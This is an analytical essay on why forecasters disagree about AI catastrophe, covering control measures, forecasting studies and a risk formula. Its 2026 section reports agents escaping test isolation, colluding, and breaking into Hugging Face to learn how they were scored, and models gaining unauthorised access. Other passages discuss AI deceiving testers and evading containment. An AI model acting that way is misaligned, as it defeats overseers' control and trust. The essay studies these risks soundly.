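If developers get no second try after a catastrophe, even a small failure rate is dangerous. Suppose a safety method works on 99 systems out of 100, and developers build 100 systems that could each cause a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is only 37%. The failures would probably not be independent, since developers copy one another's methods and mistakes, and surviving the first few systems would be some evidence that the method was sound.

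The argument depends on a sharp line between systems whose failures people can recover from and those whose failures they can't. If abilities grow gradually and many AI systems of similar strength check one another, an early failure might do serious damage and still leave people able to respond. There is "no second try" only if the fourth claim, about society's defences, is false for the system in question. The point about training shows that a system's goals may differ from the intended ones, but not how often they will or how often the difference will be deadly.

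### Control as an ordinary task

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" broadly enough to include even electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but argue that a capable system gains power only if people give it access or fail to stop it from taking access. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nobody could keep a superintelligence from gaining power, so they think the outcome depends entirely on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in shaping an AI's goals and want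 to limit its power instead.

Many methods for containing AI come from older branches of engineering. A company can give an AI agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold. A simpler and more reliable AI can check the work of a more capable one. Requiring a person to approve every action seems less promising, because either the person will start approving everything or the company will lose business to a less careful competitor.

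Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies often race to cut corners on safety, citing steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. In their account, such races end when regulation makes each company bear the cost of its own accidents. Their main modern example is self-driving cars. Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. Regulation has worked less well for social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because armies have strong reasons to race and do not answer to ordinary safety regulators.

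On the fourth claim, they argue that the main defences should lie outside the AI. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will use it to sell shoes or steal passwords, so email filters, secure browsers and staff training have to prevent the theft. The same defences would help against an AI that acted on harmful goals of its own. On a slide for a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of people's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

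Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in November 2026, with Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It announces a research organisation that will study how institutions can adapt to AI. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first trials. They treat alignment as one defence among many. They want resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, to be the central defence, and they call it the most neglected. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. If so, the fourth claim describes what society could do with more effort, and anyone estimating s for the next few years should base the estimate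 on the defences that already exist.

### Replies on both sides

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind some of the early forecasts of AGI. It agrees that methods like Narayanan and Kapoor's are valuable while AI is close to human level, and might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and had little ability to act on its own. But the group expects AI to improve itself far beyond that level, and argues that the comparison with email fraud then no longer holds. A good password is enough against an ordinary criminal but not against a national intelligence agency determined to get into a particular person's phone. Intelligence agencies know this about one another, so they also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

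Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much stronger than its overseers, because the overseers will have AI too. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events, or much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails badly, their case for control becomes much weaker. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why skill in either field should stop at the level of the best humans alive today.

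The two sides also disagree about what testing can reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that breaks traffic laws or steals when told to get paperclips "as quickly as possible." They argue that its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This works for a system that shows its faults early, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about one that behaves well until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, because defenders can examine the inside of a model and better AI will help them detect lies. Whether detection improves faster than deception is an open empirical question.

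A third dispute is about how to treat the risk while it remains uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty lies in how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear forecasts are uncertain in much the same way. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter at 40% or more. The group also notes that in early 2020 some people considered a coronavirus pandemic too speculative to worry about. The pandemic shows that a speculative risk can be real, although many other speculative risks have come to nothing.

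Kapoor and colleagues write that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics share a "technological determinism" in which superintelligence overcomes every obstacle posed by laws, organisations and habits. Those obstacles do slow the spread of useful products. A hospital, for example, may take years to adopt a new tool. But they would do less against an AI that broke into the hospital's computers, since it would not need the hospital to adopt anything. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the "normal technology" view that control needs no breakthroughs, but accepts its practical advice that society should strengthen its defences quickly.

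Much of this dispute arises because the two sides have different systems in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor say control is tractable if AI is not much more capable than people working with AI. The AI Futures Project says control alone will fail once AI is far more capable than that. Both claims can be true. In the three-question formula, q applies only to a system that could cause a catastrophe, so some of Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism belongs under the questions of possibility or timing. They also think people could contain more dangerous systems than their critics believe possible, but measuring that difference requires asking both sides about the same system.

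### The record of 2026

Little evidence existed about how developers behave when they lose control of their systems until July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

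The incident is strong evidence against the third claim for present systems, because one of the best-funded developers failed to keep its agents inside a test. It also weakens one part of the "normal technology" case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than from developing it, but these agents attacked an outside company before anyone had deployed them. However, the agents were not trying to hurt anyone, people discovered the attack, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

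Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given it real internet access. The cases are therefore stronger evidence of human error than of any wish to escape. They also show how slowly a developer can detect such incidents, since Anthropic did not find one from January until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed a set of records. A later search of roughly 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

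Both sides of the debate could have predicted incidents like these, so the incidents provide little evidence for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that weak systems failed visibly and developers responded. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the fixes are for systems that were never able to overpower humanity. A better test would be whether serious incidents become rarer as agents become more capable. If they do, and developers can still detect them, that would favour the engineering view for those systems.

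On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the resulting pause the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September.

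OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A fast stop helps only if somebody notices the failure and gives the order before the harm becomes irreversible.

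During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The developer would have to show that the risk is low, rather than leaving others to show that it is high. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching those industries' rigor will be hard, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Evidence from one model may therefore not apply to the next, which is a milder version of Yudkowsky and Soares's point about testing.

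The pauses show that a leading company can stop for safety reasons while its competitors continue. But they were short, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would accept a year-long pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company's new monitoring adds about a fifth to its computing costs. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives.

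Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join the August pause, arguing that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping development altogether. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that rival companies might coordinate a voluntary pause, but Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) notes that agreement could be difficult.

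Anthropic based its confidence on its 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. In it, the company argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows of would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know of is very unlikely. If a model did have severe hidden misalignment in all its behaviour, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

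METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

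In the formula's terms, the review is mostly evidence about arrival. If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, the catastrophe-capable system does not yet exist, and the model's good record is little evidence about q. The reassurance also weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

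## What crux-finding exercises have found

We can't tell from the record so far who is right about containment. Two research projects have instead tried to identify exactly where the sides disagree. One paid 22 people to argue with each other for eight weeks. The other used language models to analyze the arguments in eight years of podcast interviews.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents look together for the sources of their disagreement and for evidence that would settle it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project in full, and the journal Risk Analysis later published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

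The institute recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

The participants all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse so severe that, for a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

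The sceptics read the main arguments for AI risk, and both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

By the end of the exercise, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to politicians and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

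The disagreement doesn't seem to have come mainly from misunderstanding. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the other side's own account. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

It is not unusual for such projects to change few minds. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

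### The value of information

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. It compared the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a person expects an answer to change their estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, have to average 20%. If they averaged 25%, she would already expect to become more worried, so she should raise her estimate now.

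The formula is:

**value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)**

D is the distance between the old estimate and the new one, on a logarithmic scale:

**D = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))**

With base-10 logarithms, D is about 0.0080 for a yes and 0.0027 for a no, so the question is worth 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. An oracle who told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so her question has about 2% of the greatest possible value.

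That percentage looks small because this scale gives modest changes very little weight. Measured in percentage points, Alice expects to move by 5.6 points on average, while the oracle would move her by 32, so her question is worth 17.5% of the maximum.

A question can also be useless for finding cruxes if its answer wouldn't change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public copy of the study's data and code, describes a sceptic called Eve (all the names are aliases) who was asked about serious AI-assisted cyberattacks. She thought they were 15% likely, but her estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 3% whether they happened or not.

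The table shows each group's median answers to some of the questions. Before considering any of the questions, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at about 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
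| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
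| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would become much less worried if five alignment researchers did, but the median sceptic wouldn't react at all. One of the five, Paul Christiano, has since become more worried. Participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only for a good reason, rather than intending to copy their peers.

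If alignment were solved, the concerned group would have almost no worry left, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. The sceptics' low estimate therefore doesn't seem to depend on expecting researchers to solve alignment.

The mathematics question seems to have resolved yes in November 2026 with the solution of the Riemann hypothesis, which was on its list. The formal answer depends on whether a panel judges that AI supplied the key pieces of the solution. In 2023 the question had no value for the median sceptic and 0.29% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant. Both groups had thus said in advance that one of AI's most impressive achievements so far would barely affect their views on catastrophe.

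Some of these numbers are fragile. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four. They answered one question both ways, about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour, so the event went from substantially raising their estimate to slightly lowering it. With only eleven people in each group, chance could also explain most of the ranking, apart from a few questions near the top.

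### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

Because a question can be informative for both sides without bringing them closer together, the institute also calculated how much each question would narrow the gap between every possible pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The question that would narrow it most was the first in the table, on whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI can replicate by itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

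The median pair for this question was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the institute combined into about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The reduction is 5.35% on the institute's logarithmic scale, the source of the headline figure of about 5%.

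All of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which nothing alarming is found and Yael becomes slightly less worried. Blake's estimate hardly changes in either case. People with very low estimates can't expect them to change much. If a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was more than a 10% chance of one day going above 1%, their estimate should already be higher than 0.1%.

Answering a question closes a large gap between two people's risk estimates only if they agree on what each answer would mean but expect different answers. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Their estimates differ only because one expects that growth and the other doesn't, so they would agree by 2030. The real participants also disagreed about what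 the answers would mean. Even if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. That would be a tenfold increase for the sceptics, but they thought there was only a 1% chance that evaluators would find those abilities.

The question resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes by 31 December 2030 that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents could get out of a test and work together, which is relevant but not the same finding.

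There may be better questions. For example, nobody asked participants what they would think if several alarming events happened together, which could move sceptics further than any single event.

### The answers under the three questions

The groups agreed on one part of the possibility question, which was whether "powerful AI" would exist by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields.

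If that powerful AI is the dangerous system in the three-question formula, nearly all the disagreement is about containment. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its estimated chance of powerful AI gives a containment failure rate of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. But many sceptics would reject the assumption, because they expected an AI able to wipe out humanity to come later. They thought powerful AI would lack important abilities, especially physical ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans, as has happened with self-driving cars.

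The two groups gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said "never". The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave a 2% chance.

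The 405-year difference is only partly about timing, though. People who keep control of very capable AI also prevent it from displacing them, so a forecaster may give a late date because they are confident in containment. The sceptics gave a 20% chance, and the concerned group 4%, that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that cost, a collective decision or something else would prevent its wide use.

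The two sides came closest to agreeing about severe harm over the next thousand years. Severe harm covered extinction, an AI-caused fall of more than half in the human population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| When severe harm first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

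In the last row, the sceptics put the total risk at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. Both the outcome and the period had changed, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the groups had disagreed only about timing. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader list of harms by the same date, it was less than five times as high. In relative terms, most of the convergence therefore comes from including milder outcomes. The longer period matters more in percentage points, since it reduces the gap from 27 points to 10.

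These figures also show which disasters the sceptics had in mind. They gave a 4% chance by 2100 to a miserable world in which people use AI to oppress one another, while the concerned group gave it 2%. The two groups disagreed most about AI deliberately causing extinction, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at about 0.02%. Their medians were closer for extinction caused by people misusing AI, where they differed by a factor of 18.

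Participants' written arguments about such scenarios fall into three groups.

Sceptics thought that few of the goals an AI might have would require everyone's death. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned group answered that an AI with some other goal might still take the land, energy and materials people depend on, or remove people because they could interfere. Sceptics considered this possible but wanted to see it happen in a real system before calling it likely.

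Participants disagreed about whether an AI could kill everyone. Sceptics stressed how widely people are scattered, and one cited Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town of nearly 10,000 people with no road access. A concerned participant replied that an AI could first spend years winning public favour and reshaping the world until few people lived out of reach. This dispute is about what a dangerous system could do, so it belongs to the question of whether catastrophe is possible. But the difficulty of killing the last few survivors can't explain most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, because their median probabilities for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants.

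A sceptic called James compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to each threat. The concerned group replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that there had been several nuclear near misses despite treaties. James also found it paradoxical that his own forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high. He expected their worry to make them work on the problem.

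Disagreements about goals and about society's response both concern containment, so this evidence suggests that people disagree least about whether catastrophe is possible, except over lethality. How much of the remaining disagreement is about timing and how much is about containment depends on which AI systems one considers dangerous.

The label "sceptic" can also be misleading, because many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying just as they would to a 25% chance.

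### Arguments taken apart by language models

An adversarial collaboration needs willing opponents and months of their time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead tried to map the same dispute from public statements. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026.

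The method sorts premises into five kinds: definitions, facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations (claims about what is good or bad). It also fills in premises that an argument needs but the speaker left unsaid. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and a third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work with the source and determined the final version. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments of thirty speakers.

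There were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and assessed whether one person could hold both. The answer was no for 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The models then searched those pairs for divergences, the points where the two arguments make incompatible claims.

Some divergences follow from others. Two people who disagree about whether a river will flood may also disagree about whether the road beside it will close. Their disagreement about the flood is the root divergence, and settling it would end the argument about the road. Koçak and colleagues counted 12,761 root divergences in the existential-risk debate.

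| Kind of claim | Average share of root divergences | Average share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remaining 4% or so of the roots. Speakers clashed over forecasts more than twice as often as expected, and over present facts about half as often as expected. The expected rates assume that speakers clash equally often over every kind of premise, in which case the two columns would match.

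The low share for evaluations suggests that the dispute is mostly about what will happen rather than what would be good, which supports leaving values out of the three-question formula. However, speakers rarely state their values, so a method based on transcripts may miss conflicts over them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated premises, and that months of direct argument in the adversarial collaboration didn't reveal a moral conflict either. The collaboration is weaker evidence, because it asked participants for probabilities and gave them little reason to discuss values. The podcast provides better evidence that the method can find disputes about values, since evaluations made up a third of the divergences when Koçak and colleagues applied it to AI companions.

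The shares do not show how much of the dispute is about possibility, timing or containment. "Dangerous AI will exist by 2035" and "governments will shut it down" are both forecasts, but the first is about timing and the second about containment. Causal claims can be about any of the three.

In the study's catalogue of arguments, ten optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a claim about timing. Optimists also commonly argued that AI lacks harmful drives because people design it, which is a claim about containment. The pessimists' most common argument, made by twelve speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for humans. Their next most common was that technology outpaces human oversight. So some optimists were arguing about timing, while the pessimists' two most common arguments were about control.

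### LeCun against Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues compared the arguments of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates are at opposite ends of the range. The two appeared in separate episodes of the podcast.

LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that developers can manage them by improving AI gradually and building countermeasures. In one of his three arguments, he said that everyone will have a personal AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that it will block manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also said that new techniques will spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

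Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence indefinitely is like building a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, with no chance to recover from a failure. The system would keep learning and changing itself during that time, and it could store parts of its code elsewhere, where no proof about its behaviour would cover them.

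The models found seven divergences, of which three were roots:

- **Pace (a forecast):** will AI's abilities arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **Recovery (a causal claim):** could many well-behaved AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- **Precedent (a fact):** does the historical pattern of new threats followed by new defences apply to a threat that allows no recovery?

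The remaining four all depended on pace, so pace is the main root of the disagreement. Both men's arguments depend on the speed of AI progress relative to safety work, not on a date, so pace bears mainly on containment. LeCun's argument would be stronger if superintelligence arrived in 2030 after many small steps than if it arrived in 2090 after one sudden leap. Recovery and precedent also belong under containment, because both concern the defences that remain when a developer fails.

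Almost all of this pair's disagreement was about one of the three questions. They agreed about the current state of the technology, and both considered human extinction unacceptable.

The models contrasted LeCun's claim that superintelligence will emerge gradually with Yampolskiy's claim that AI will keep improving and modifying itself, but both could be true. The two men's conclusions are also partly compatible, since people manage many risks without a permanent guarantee of safety. A live debate might have fixed this weakness in the comparison, because LeCun could have asked whether Yampolskiy expects a sudden jump, and Yampolskiy could have asked how long LeCun's countermeasures have to last.

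The wider results share this limitation. They also come from a single podcast, whose host chose the guests and the questions. Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so one unusual argument can produce many divergences, though Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error.

### Worldviews beneath the answers

Some participants in the adversarial collaboration gave worrying answers to the separate questions but still put the overall risk very low. In a recorded call, Blake told Wesley, a concerned participant, that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how this fitted with Blake's overall estimate of about one in a thousand. Blake admitted it might seem inconsistent.

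The moderator suggested that Blake saw the future as so complex that the scenarios they had discussed were only a few among a vast number, and that humanity would somehow be fine in nearly all the others. Blake thought this explanation was perhaps fair. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" and argued that most of the ways the world could change radically would leave no humans alive.

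A participant, Teshi, described the same difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply the probabilities and get a small probability of extinction. The concerned group lists what must go right for humanity to survive and gets a small probability of survival, as Soares did in his reply to Carlsmith. The three-question formula follows the sceptics' pattern. It includes Blake's very high q but not the reason for it, which is a general expectation that the world will get by somehow.

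Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, and trusted such arguments more. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues points to a similar divide. They sum up the existential-risk debate as "design versus emergence", in which optimists see AI as a product whose makers can foresee and control its behaviour, while pessimists see a process that goes beyond what humans can foresee. A person's view on this could shape their answers about both timing and containment.

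Readers of the institute's summary doubted that these were general worldviews. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long arguments only about AI, which would look more like special pleading than a worldview. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so sceptics can point to history, while anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory to explain it.

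A third reader accepted this but didn't consider it an excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, no matter who has to make them. If such an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is evidence against it. This objection has some merit, but those records come mostly from questions about the next year or two, and superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether the two groups would treat long arguments the same way in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse.

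## How the three answers depend on one another

A person's outlook, such as where they stand on "design versus emergence", could push their answers about timing and containment in the same direction. The answers can also affect each other directly. If researchers need 20 years to learn how to control a dangerous system, their chance of success depends on whether it arrives in five years or in fifty. The formula π × F(H) × (1 − q) leaves this out because it uses the same q whatever the arrival date.

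### The same containment odds, different risks

Suppose Dana and Emil both set π at 0.95, and both think that a catastrophe-capable system, if possible, has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. They also agree that people have a 50% chance of containing the system if it arrives by the end of 2030, and a 90% chance if it arrives later. They differ only about dates. Dana assigns 60 of the 90 percentage points to arrival by the end of 2030, and Emil assigns 10.

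| | Dana | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives by 2030 and escapes containment | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Arrives in 2031–2100 and escapes containment | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Total, times 0.95 | about 31% | about 12% |

If they had both used one fixed containment rate, say 80%, they would both have got about 17%. To show the difference, the formula needs a separate q for each period:

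**risk = π × [f₁ × (1 − q₁) + f₂ × (1 − q₂) + …]**

Here f₁ is the probability that the system arrives in the first period, given that it is possible, and q₁ is the probability that people contain it if it arrives then.

Dana and Emil agree on the chance of containment for any given arrival date, but they disagree about when arrival is likely. If a pollster asked each for a single chance of containment, Dana would say about 63% and Emil about 86%, because each would average over the dates they expect. Both would also give a 90% chance of arrival by 2100, so the pollster would wrongly conclude that they agree about timing and disagree about containment.

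Something similar may have happened in the adversarial collaboration, where both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Part of their apparent disagreement about containment may have been about when in the century it would arrive. But there is a limit to how much dates can explain. Dana and Emil both think containment is five times as likely to fail early as late, so Dana's risk can be at most five times Emil's, whatever dates they choose. The failure rates implied by the two groups' answers differed by a factor of more than 170. Dates alone could produce that gap only if everyone agreed that containment was at least 170 times as likely to fail at one date as at another.

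Dana and Emil would also react differently if 2031 began and nobody had built a dangerous system. Dana's estimate of the risk would fall to about 6.6% and Emil's to about 8.4%, so Dana would no longer be the more worried of the two. Her confidence that such a system is possible at all would also fall, from 95% to 88%, because she had thought it would probably exist by then. Emil's would hardly change. Evidence about timing can therefore also affect how likely someone thinks it is that a dangerous system is possible.

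The example assumes that a later arrival is safer. The usual reason is that researchers, lawmakers and people who maintain society's defences would have longer to prepare, and might learn from smaller accidents. The extra time helps only if people use it, and delay can also make things worse. By 2060 many more developers might have the computing power to build a dangerous system, and the leading developers might care less about safety than today's do.

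People who accept the link can still disagree about its strength. One contributor to *Forecasting thread* (2022), an online discussion of how AI risk varies with arrival dates, thought timing mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". The contributor gave a 60% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 55% for the 2030s, 50% for 2040 to 2060, and 45% after that. Weighted by how likely the contributor thought each period was, the overall risk was about 50%, and certainty that AGI would arrive after 2060 would have lowered it only to 45%.

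### How containment affects timing

Expectations about containment can change the arrival date. If governments doubt that developers can control the next generation of systems, they may restrict it, which lowers F(H) for early dates. If developers are confident in their safeguards, they may build faster. Good safeguards also make AI more useful to customers, attracting money that speeds development. Early arrival could therefore be a sign that control was fairly easy, which would partly offset the shorter time to prepare.

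The answer to the possibility question also affects containment. If physics or diminishing returns kept machines only slightly above the best humans, a catastrophe might still be possible, but well-organised people with good tools would have a fair chance of stopping it. That chance is lower if machines can far exceed human ability. Two people can both set π at 0.95 while imagining very different machines, and their values of q are then not comparable.

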